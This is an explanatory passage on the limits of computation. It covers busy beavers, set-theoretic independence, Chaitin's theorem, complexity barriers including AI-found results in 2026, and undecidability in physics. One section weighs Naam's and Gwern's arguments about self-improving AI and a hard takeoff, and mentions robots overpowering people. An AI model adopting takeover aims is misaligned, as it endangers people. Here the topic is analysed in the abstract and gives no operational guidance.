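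Anyone who proves a value for BB(6) will also have proved that Antihydra either stops within that many steps or never stops. The bbchallenge community calls machines like Antihydra Cryptids, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists more than a dozen with six states. Other undecided machines are still being settled, increasingly by AI systems. By the community's count, which treats equivalent machines as one, 964 six-state machines remained undecided on 8 September 2026 and 608 on 30 October. Nobody has shown that the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to settle Antihydra, so it is currently an unsolved problem rather than a known limit.

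### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Gödel's second theorem implies that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, if consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(n) once the number of states n is large enough. A machine can be designed to go through all possible proofs in the theory and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but the theory cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n) for the machine's number of states or any larger number. The same is true of the standard system, ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice.

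To find out how small such a machine can be, people have to build one. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described one with 7,910 states. Its behaviour depends on a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published a proof that the statement is independent. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history of the record, of which these are the main stages:

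| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| July 2025 | 549 | Andrew J. Wade |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

On 5 September 2026, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked AI companies to spend heavily on reducing the record, which the post gave as 549. Wade had reached 432 a year earlier. Within seven weeks of the post, people working partly with AI had halved that figure.

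The smallest number of states n for which set theory cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. The lower bound is 6 because the proof for five states can be carried out in set theory. The upper bound has fallen because people have become better at writing compact machines, and it may still be far too high. Scott Aaronson once conjectured that set theory cannot prove the value of BB(20). Later, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he considered lowering the guess to 7, 8 or 9 states.

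Large cardinal axioms move the threshold, because a system that includes them can prove that the 215-state machine never stops. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine whose halting one such system can neither prove nor disprove.

### Chaitin's theorem

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a form of incompleteness that concerns the length of programs. In a given programming language, the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near one million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

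According to Chaitin's theorem, every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can list has a limit L. The system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

If a system had no such limit, then for any number L someone could write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity greater than L, then prints that string and stops. The program consists of a search routine of fixed length and the number L, which takes up only as many bits as it has binary digits. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits, yet it prints a string that the system has proved no program that short can print. The system can also check the program's finite run, so it proves a contradiction, which a consistent system cannot do.

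Only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, so nearly all statements of the form "this string has a complexity greater than L" are true, yet the system can prove none of them. But mathematicians rarely need to know that a particular string lacks a short program, and file-compression software finds short descriptions without having to prove that no shorter one exists.

Chaitin's theorem restricts only statements about the length of programs. People sometimes read it more broadly, as a rule that a theory cannot prove anything more complicated than itself, but Peano arithmetic has a limit L of its own and still proves theorems of any length.

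### Typical programs

Turing's theorem implies that every halting tester fails on some program, but such programs could be common or extremely rare. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end but extends infinitely to the right. They proved that a single algorithm can correctly decide whether almost all of these machines halt, in the sense that the proportion it handles approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

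The algorithm works because most random programs crash early. As long as a machine with randomly chosen instructions keeps entering new states, it moves left and right at random. If it has many states, it will very probably fall off the left edge of the tape before it returns to a state it has already used, and the algorithm only has to check for this. The result therefore tells us little about programs that people write for a purpose. The argument also requires the tape to have an edge, so it does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions.

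In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Cristian Calude and Michael Stay showed how to compute a cut-off time after which a program that is still running has only a tiny chance of ever stopping. Waiting longer makes this chance as small as one likes. The calculation requires an assumption about how likely different running times are, and it leaves room for exceptions. The instructions of the six-state champion fit into 56 bits, yet it stops only after vastly more than 2<sup>56</sup> steps.

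For software that people use, the best evidence comes from tools that prove that programs stop. These tools use a method that Turing described in 1949. For example, a loop that subtracts 1 from a whole number x for as long as x is greater than zero must stop, because x gets smaller each time round and the loop ends when x reaches zero. To prove that a more complicated loop stops, one has to find a quantity that also keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

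A single quantity of this kind can be hard to find. Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko developed a method that combines several simple ones, and described it for a general audience in *Proving Program Termination* (2011). Their tool checks that any series of consecutive passes through a loop lowers at least one of the quantities. They used it at Microsoft on Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the computer. Turing's theorem still applies to such tools, so they sometimes give no answer.

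Language models also do well at judging whether programs terminate, though no one designed them for this task. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,328 C programs from an international competition for verification tools. The competition awards two points for correctly stating that a program always terminates, deducts 32 if the program can run for ever, and gives zero for "unknown". The researchers took ten answers from a model for each program and counted any disagreement among them as "unknown". On this scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind the specialised tool PROTON.

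The models were much worse at giving proofs. When a program could run for ever, they had to describe an endless path through it that a checking tool could confirm. GPT-5 did this for about 41 per cent of the programs it correctly identified as non-terminating. Performance also fell as programs grew longer. *CWM* (2025), which introduces an open-weight model for writing code, includes a similar test with programs translated into Python. Its designers expected the test to be difficult because the halting problem is undecidable, but two models answered about 94 per cent of the questions correctly at the first attempt.

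Both tests use programs whose behaviour was already known, so neither contains anything like Antihydra. But they show that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be mostly manageable in the cases programmers meet.

### Computers with finite memory

Turing's theorem depends on unlimited memory. Suppose a machine has 300 bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, and receives no input while it runs. It can be in at most 2<sup>300</sup> configurations. Each configuration determines the next, so if one recurs, the machine loops forever. After 2<sup>300</sup> steps, it must have either stopped or repeated a configuration. A larger computer could therefore decide whether the machine halts by running it and counting the steps.

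This method is correct but useless in practice. The number 2<sup>300</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is about 20 billion times the Telepolis essay's estimate of the number of protons in the known universe. Counting that high at a billion billion steps per second would take more than 10<sup>54</sup> times the age of the universe. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has over a hundred billion bits, rather than 300.

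So the halting problem for real computers is decidable, although solving it by brute force is impractical. A proof can sometimes replace brute force. For example, a machine that counts down to zero from the largest number its memory can hold may need nearly 2<sup>300</sup> steps, but it will obviously stop. Whether every machine of this size has such a shortcut is a question about how much computation is needed, which Turing's theorem does not cover.

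### Long-open problems and independent statements

A small Turing machine can also encode a famous problem. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A problem like this can seem independent of the axioms when it stays open for generations.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this suspicion. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Programmers have known since 2016 how to build a 744-state machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false, and by October 2026 they had reduced it to 95 states. If the hypothesis were independent of ZFC, it would be true, because a false hypothesis would make the machine stop, and ZFC can check a finite run.

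On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found while working with the AI model Claude (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A day later, after several independently written programs had checked it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The machines built to search for a counterexample will therefore never halt.

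Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a proof in Lean does not automatically give one in ZFC, although few proofs in ordinary mathematics need the extra strength. In either case, 167 years without a proof were no sign that the hypothesis could not be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar history. In 1965 James Randels outlined a machine with fewer than 400 states that would stop only if the theorem were false, and nobody knew whether it would stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

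However, some natural statements are independent of a standard system. Goodstein's theorem, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove, concerns sequences that anyone can calculate. One such sequence starts from 4, written as 2<sup>2</sup>. Replacing every 2 with a 3 gives 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next step is to write 26 using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. The sequence continues 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it reaches zero after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

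Goodstein's proof resembles the argument about loops. It assigns each term of the sequence a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. These quantities are infinite numbers rather than whole numbers, and come from the same long ordering that Gentzen used to prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every such sequence reaches zero, though it can prove this for any particular starting number, because the calculation carried out to its end is a proof.

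Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977. It strengthens a theorem by Frank Ramsey about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. For example, Ramsey's theorem implies that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. It also covers larger groups and relations among three or more people at a time. Paris and Harrington numbered the people and required the group that the theorem guarantees to have at least as many members as the smallest number in it. Peano arithmetic proves Ramsey's theorem for finite collections but cannot prove this version.

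Peano arithmetic can't prove either theorem because the quantities involved grow too fast. The size of the collection that Paris and Harrington's theorem requires and the length of Goodstein's sequences both grow faster than any computable function that Peano arithmetic can prove has a value for every input. The busy beaver function grows even faster than these two.

ZFC easily proves both theorems, so mathematicians know that they are true. Friedman has spent decades looking for equally simple statements about finite objects that ZFC cannot settle, and the 7,910-state machine is based on a statement he found in that search. Nobody has shown that ZFC cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture or any other famous open problem about whole numbers.

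## Limits on cost rather than possibility

The halting problem for a computer with 300 bits of memory has a solution that nobody can use, because it may take 2<sup>300</sup> steps. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a problem requires grows with the size of the input, usually written n. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson compares the differences in step count that matter in this field to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

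By convention, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. If the number of steps grows exponentially as 2<sup>n</sup>, each extra unit of input doubles the work. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps per second needs a hundred-thousandth of a second for n<sup>2</sup> steps and about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

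### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, there are yes-or-no questions that some program answers in about n<sup>3</sup> steps but that no program answers in about n<sup>2</sup> steps. The proof adds a time limit to the program `contrary` from the halting proof:

```
timed_contrary(p):
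    n = length of p
    run p on its own text for at most n^3 steps
    if p has answered "yes":
        answer "no"
    else:
        answer "yes"
```

This program always finishes. Suppose a faster program q gave the same answers in about n<sup>2</sup> steps. We can make the text of q longer by adding comments, which do not affect its answers. Since n<sup>3</sup> grows faster than n<sup>2</sup>, a long enough version of q will finish within the time limit when it runs on its own text. `timed_contrary` then gives the opposite answer to q on that text, so the two programs do not give the same answers.

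The same argument works for longer time limits, so some problems certainly need exponential time. Reductions extend the result to more familiar problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that determining the winner from a chess position takes exponential time if the board can be any size. Their theorem does not cover ordinary chess, which has a board of fixed size.

Deciding statements in Presburger arithmetic, the complete and decidable theory of whole numbers with addition, takes even more computation. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every algorithm for doing so takes at least 2 to the power of 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. A theory can therefore fall outside the scope of Gödel's theorem and still contain short statements that no computer could settle in practice by any general method.

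### Sorting by comparison

The limit on sorting speed is much lower, and programmers have almost reached it. Suppose a program can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can start in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to find out which one. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>k</sup> orders. Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64, so the program needs at least seven in the worst case.

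For large n, this minimum is close to n log₂ n. For a million items, it is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 18.95 million, so no future method of this kind can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.5 per cent.

But the proof covers only methods that compare items. A program can sort a million exam papers marked from 0 to 100 by making 101 piles, one for each possible mark, and putting each paper on the pile for its mark. It handles each paper once and never compares two papers.

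### NP-hardness and the unproved assumption

For many important problems, nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Sixty cities have about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> possible round trips. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but every known method that always finds the shortest trip takes exponential time on some lists.

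Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed round trip to see whether it is under 10,000 kilometres. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

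A problem known to be NP-hard can be used to prove that others are. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a road network allows a round trip that visits each of n towns exactly once. We can turn this into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 2 if not. The network allows such a trip exactly when the shortest tour has length n, so the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard too.

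Almost all complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hardness proof therefore shows that a problem has no fast and fully general method if P ≠ NP, whereas Turing's impossibility theorem doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. This is decidable, because a computer can try every string of up to n symbols, but for a thousand symbols the search would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. Gödel wrote that if a machine could decide the question in a number of steps proportional to n or n<sup>2</sup>, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs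 to NP. If P = NP, computers could find proofs of reasonable length in reasonable time, provided the algorithm was fast in practice, and Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics would largely come true despite Gödel's and Turing's theorems.

The diagonal argument alone cannot settle whether P equals NP. A program like `timed_contrary` only runs other programs and reverses their answers, so the argument would still work if all programs could consult an "oracle" that instantly answered some hard question. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so an argument that works with every oracle cannot prove either answer.

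Theorists have made progress on a related question about formulas. The determinant and the permanent of a grid of numbers are both sums of products, with one number taken from each row and column. The only difference is that some of the products in the determinant have minus signs. The determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. Theorists had long regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but it does not imply P ≠ NP. The proofs also leave a wide gap, since they show only that the number of steps needed grows faster than any polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for an n-by-n grid.

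### Two ceilings found in 2026

In autumn 2026, two long-standing questions about how much computation a task requires received exact answers. One concerned multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices, which can be divided into blocks again and again. Doubling n then makes the work seven times greater instead of eight, so the work grows as n<sup>2.81</sup>.

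Researchers spent the next half-century lowering this exponent and had reached about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n<sup>2</sup> entries. Many expected 2 to be attainable, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes it as the field's goal.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). On 2 October, OpenAI published a method that achieves it. Several researchers soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out OpenAI's method. At that point the only known barrier was that this type of argument could not go below 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can. For every n ≥ 2, multiplying two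 n-by-n matrices takes at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions the method uses.

The proof is by contradiction. It uses networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, and any such network needs a minimum amount of computational resources. A faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress these networks repeatedly until they needed less than that minimum.

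This limit is real, and nobody had predicted its value. Progress had almost stopped near 2.37, but the limit turned out to be lower, though still above the goal of 2. It applies to the growth in the number of arithmetic operations needed for exact answers, not to how fast chips can perform them, and Maier expects no change in practical computing.

The other result concerns approximate answers. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks of points, each to be given one of a fixed number of colours. Every link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point fixes the colours of all the points connected to it. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to be broken,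 the problem becomes so hard that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99 per cent of the rules from those where no colouring satisfies more than 1 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as one where even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find.

Suppose an organiser wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of acquaintances as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that, on average, separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division does. Theorists have shown that if Khot's conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is also NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture also implies that, for a series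 of optimisation problems, the standard technique already gives the best approximation that a fast method can guarantee.

Unlike the limit for matrices, this one depends on P ≠ NP. It also applies only to guarantees that cover every guest list, and on many lists a fast method will do better than 87.8 per cent.

### Barriers that fell the same autumn

Other suspected limits turned out not to exist. In 1971 Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. One of the results released on 6 October is a method that takes slightly fewer. Aaronson describes it as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The n log n limit for sorting by comparison has been proved, so it cannot be overturned in this way.

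Linear programming is a more important case. A factory that makes several products from limited labour and materials might use it to find the most profitable mix. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that a computer can solve such problems in polynomial time. But his method needs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, even if the number of products and materials stays the same. For decades nobody knew whether a polynomial-time method could avoid these extra operations.

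On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of operations is at most a polynomial that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

OpenAI solved the other problem on the same day, and this time the answer was a limit. The possible production plans form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that a reasonably short path always joins any two corners. Kalai, who had led an online collaboration on the problem in 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that the conjecture is false.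 On some solids, every path between certain corners is too long, so no version of the method that moves only along edges can run in polynomial time.

The limit applies to the simplex method, and another method solves the same problem quickly. Practical versions of the simplex method can also avoid the limit. Huiberts points out that they shift the constraints slightly, and that she and her colleagues had already proved that methods of this kind run in polynomial time. She adds that the smallest solid in the disproof seems to have 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions.

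### Naam's argument about self-improving AI

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly designs ever better successors, on the grounds that the computing time a problem requires can grow much faster than the problem itself. His main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N<sup>2</sup> for a system of size N. If designing intelligence is also an N<sup>2</sup> problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

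In a simple model, designing a mind of ability A takes A<sup>2</sup> units of work, and a designer of ability A does A units a year. The human team has ability 1. An AI of ability 2 does two units of work in a year, which is enough to design a successor of ability √2, or about 1.41. That successor is more able than the human team but only about 70 per cent as able as the AI that designed it.

However, the team needed four years to build the AI, because a mind of ability 2 takes four units of work. If the AI also gets four years, it does eight units of work, and its successor has ability √8, or about 2.83, which is 1.41 times the AI's own. Naam's figure therefore depends on giving the AI a quarter of the time the team had.

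Even with four years for each generation, this model has a ceiling. A mind of ability 4 does 16 units of work in that time, just enough to design another of ability 4. The ceiling comes from assuming that every generation has the same fixed time and has to start its design from nothing. If each generation can build on the previous design, it pays only for the improvement, and the ceiling disappears:

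| Generation | One year each, from nothing | Four years each, from nothing | Four years each, building on the last design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 1.19 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Long run | Falls towards 1 | Rises towards 4 | Rises by about 2 per generation |

The difficulty grows as the square of ability in all three columns. In the last column, ability rises steadily without limit but does not explode. Faster computers would add to this growth, and Naam acknowledged in a follow-up post that his charts left out the benefit of new hardware over time.

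Naam's conclusion would be better supported if the work of designing minds grew much more steeply with their ability. If the total work doubled with each unit of ability, each further unit would eventually take almost twice as long as the one before, even with accumulated designs and a fixed stock of computers. In practice, progress would look much like a plateau. But no theorem establishes how this work grows, and Naam took his N<sup>2</sup> from chemistry. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compares the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which means multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

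### The general argument and the replies

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that an AI can always copy itself, so its successor need never be less able than it is. The essay also reconstructs the general argument behind claims like Naam's:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder, such as planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks.
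2. Agents can solve such tasks only for small inputs.
3. The best agent can therefore handle inputs only slightly larger than others can.
4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so will all of them together.
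8. Intelligent AI will therefore change little in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false.

NP-hardness concerns methods that find exact answers in every case, which few practical tasks require. The travelling salesman problem is the standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities and proved it optimal. A program can do this without checking every trip, by using linear programming to calculate a lower bound on the length of any trip and then narrowing the gap between that bound and the best trip it has found.

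By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one, or less than half a kilometre in every thousand. Removing the remaining error would be worth little to a delivery company.

These successes do not carry over to every hard problem. When distances are ordinary distances on a flat map, a fast method can provably get as close to the shortest trip as one likes. For dividing guests between two rooms, the Unique Games result rules out any such guarantee if P ≠ NP. Anyone relying on approximation has to check how good an approximation the problem allows, or show that the cases met in practice are easier than the worst ones.

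Randomness is probably a less effective way around these limits. Programs that make random choices are often simpler and faster, and running them several times can make errors as rare as one likes. But most theorists believe that randomness never turns a problem that needs exponential time into one that needs only polynomial time. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the corresponding statement for programs with very little memory.

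Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. Two programs whose running times both grow as n<sup>2</sup> belong to the same class even if one is a thousand times faster. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes on this point, notes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To overpower people, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

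The benefit of extra computing power depends on how fast running time grows with input size n. If it grows as n<sup>2</sup>, a thousand times more power can solve a problem about 32 times larger in the same time. If it grows as 2<sup>n</sup>, the same increase adds only about ten to n. More hardware therefore helps considerably with Naam's N<sup>2</sup> but little with exponential difficulty, where the premise that the best agent can handle only slightly larger inputs is close to correct.

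The argument then holds only if small advantages bring small rewards, but in competition they often bring large ones. A runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. Under the rating formula, the program would score about 94 per cent of the points against him and, if there were no draws, win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Small gains can also compound over many decisions, and a company can run many copies of a successful AI.

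A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to argue that a mouse is 284 times as clever. Humans have about 86 billion. The returns from additional neurons seem to diminish all the way up to humans, yet the difference between human brains and those of other animals has transformed the planet. So diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects, though this does not show that the next increase in intelligence would have effects on the same scale.

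The strongest evidence against the general argument now comes from mathematics. Finding proofs of limited length, the problem Gödel raised with von Neumann, is NP-complete, so by the first three premises a machine should be only slightly better at it than people. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found with AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had sought for over twenty years. The proofs mathematicians want are evidently not the hardest cases of the problem.

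### Complexity as a guide to difficulty

A problem's complexity class is evidence of how hard the problem will be in practice, even if it does not settle the matter, because polynomial algorithms have usually proved usable and exponential ones unusable. *10 quick takes about AGI* comes close to denying this when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be faster in practice than one that takes n<sup>10,000</sup>, although only the second is polynomial, but Aaronson points out that such algorithms rarely turn up.

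Typical cases can also be hard. Calculating discrete logarithms, a problem used in cryptography, is known to be as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. Aaronson thinks anyone who rejects what complexity theory suggests about a particular problem should say which assumption fails. For instance, a critic might predict that the cases met in practice have structure that makes them easy, which others can then test.

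Cryptographers design ciphers so that random cases will be hard, and approximate answers are no use because a nearly correct key does not decrypt the message. Even *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that a superintelligence would be unable to break some ciphers. A spy can still read the message without solving the mathematical problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs and stealing private keys.

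## Carrying undecidability into physics

The halting problem is about programs, so physicists need a reduction to prove that a question about a magnet or a stream of water is undecidable. They describe a physical model whose states represent the states of a Turing machine and whose laws carry out the machine's instructions. Then they choose an event in the model that happens if and only if the machine halts. A general method for predicting whether that event happens would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

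The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970, shows that undecidability can arise from very simple laws. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some small patterns travel across the grid, and enthusiasts have used streams of them as signals to build all the parts of a computer. The Game of Life is therefore Turing-complete, meaning it can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

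Ordinary computers show that matter can compute, but their memory is finite, and the halting problem is decidable for machines with finite memory. Turing's theorem applies to a physical model only if the model can represent an unlimited tape, which always requires some idealisation.

### A particle as a computer

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore encoded a Turing machine's whole tape in the position of a single particle. Suppose the tape holds only 0s and 1s. The symbol the machine is reading and those to its right become, in order, the binary digits of a number y. The symbols to the left, starting with the nearest, become the binary digits of a number x. Together x and y give the particle's position in a square.

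If the symbols on the left are 01 and those on the right are 1011, with zeros beyond, then x is 0.25 and y is 0.6875. When the head moves one place to the right, the leading 1 of y becomes the leading digit of x, so the point jumps to x = 0.625 and y = 0.375. Applied to the whole square, this move stretches it to twice its height, squeezes it to half its width, and sets its top and bottom halves side by side. Rewriting a symbol shifts the point by a fixed amount, and extra digits can record the machine's internal condition. The machine stops when the point enters a certain region. Moore argued that a particle moving in three dimensions can go through the same steps if the forces on it have the right shape.

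No algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether such a particle will ever reach that region. Chaos makes forecasts fail when the starting point is known only approximately, but this obstacle remains even when it is known exactly. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a "demon" that could predict the entire future from complete knowledge of the present (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If the demon had to use one algorithm for all cases, it could not predict from some starting points whether Moore's particle would reach the region.

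The unlimited tape depends on assuming that the particle has an exact position, with infinitely many meaningful digits. Blank tape corresponds to an endless row of zeros, so a wrong digit far along is a stray mark that the machine may later read. Each move to the right doubles any error in y. In a square one metre wide, an error the size of a proton's radius grows to about a metre after fifty such moves.

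Real particles are also subject to small random disturbances. In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that even a little noise destroys this kind of Turing-completeness, and that an algorithm can then compute how the system behaves on average in the long run. Noise makes the particle's next few moves harder to predict, but it removes the undecidability, and a real particle could at most imitate a machine with a short tape.

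### The spectral gap

The best-known result of this kind concerns the spectral gap of materials near absolute zero. The gap is the smallest amount of energy that can lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. A material with a gap does not respond to disturbances weaker than the gap, while a gapless one responds to arbitrarily weak disturbances. Physicists also look for a closing gap as a sign that a material is changing phase.

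In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that the spectral gap is undecidable for particles on a square lattice, where each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours and the interactions are the same everywhere. No algorithm can take a description of the interactions and tell, in every case, whether the infinite lattice has a spectral gap.

Their proof builds a computer into the lowest-energy state:

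1. The interactions favour a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, which never repeats exactly. It comes from a set of tiles that the mathematician Raphael Robinson designed in 1971.
2. Along one edge of each square, the particles' joint quantum state records a run of a Turing machine, with all the steps superposed. Larger squares have room for longer runs. The machine reads its input from the digits of a number that sets the strength of some of the interactions.
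3. Halting costs a little energy. If the machine never stops, no square pays. If it does stop, every square large enough to hold the complete run pays, and the total cost grows without limit as the lattice grows.
4. Additional states of the particles convert this difference in energy into the presence or absence of a gap.

Whether the infinite lattice has a gap therefore depends on whether the machine stops. The result requires an infinite lattice, exact interaction strengths, and particles with an enormous number of possible states. No known material has interactions like these.

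A finite sample always has a definite gap, and an algorithm can calculate it from a finite table of numbers. The table may be far too large to use, since 300 particles with two states each already need 2<sup>300</sup> rows, but this is a practical limit. For finite samples, the undecidability leaves only a difficulty in drawing conclusions about large samples from small ones. According to Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable*, a single extra atom could switch the lattice from gapless to gapped or back, and Cubitt points out that nobody can predict in general when or whether this will happen.

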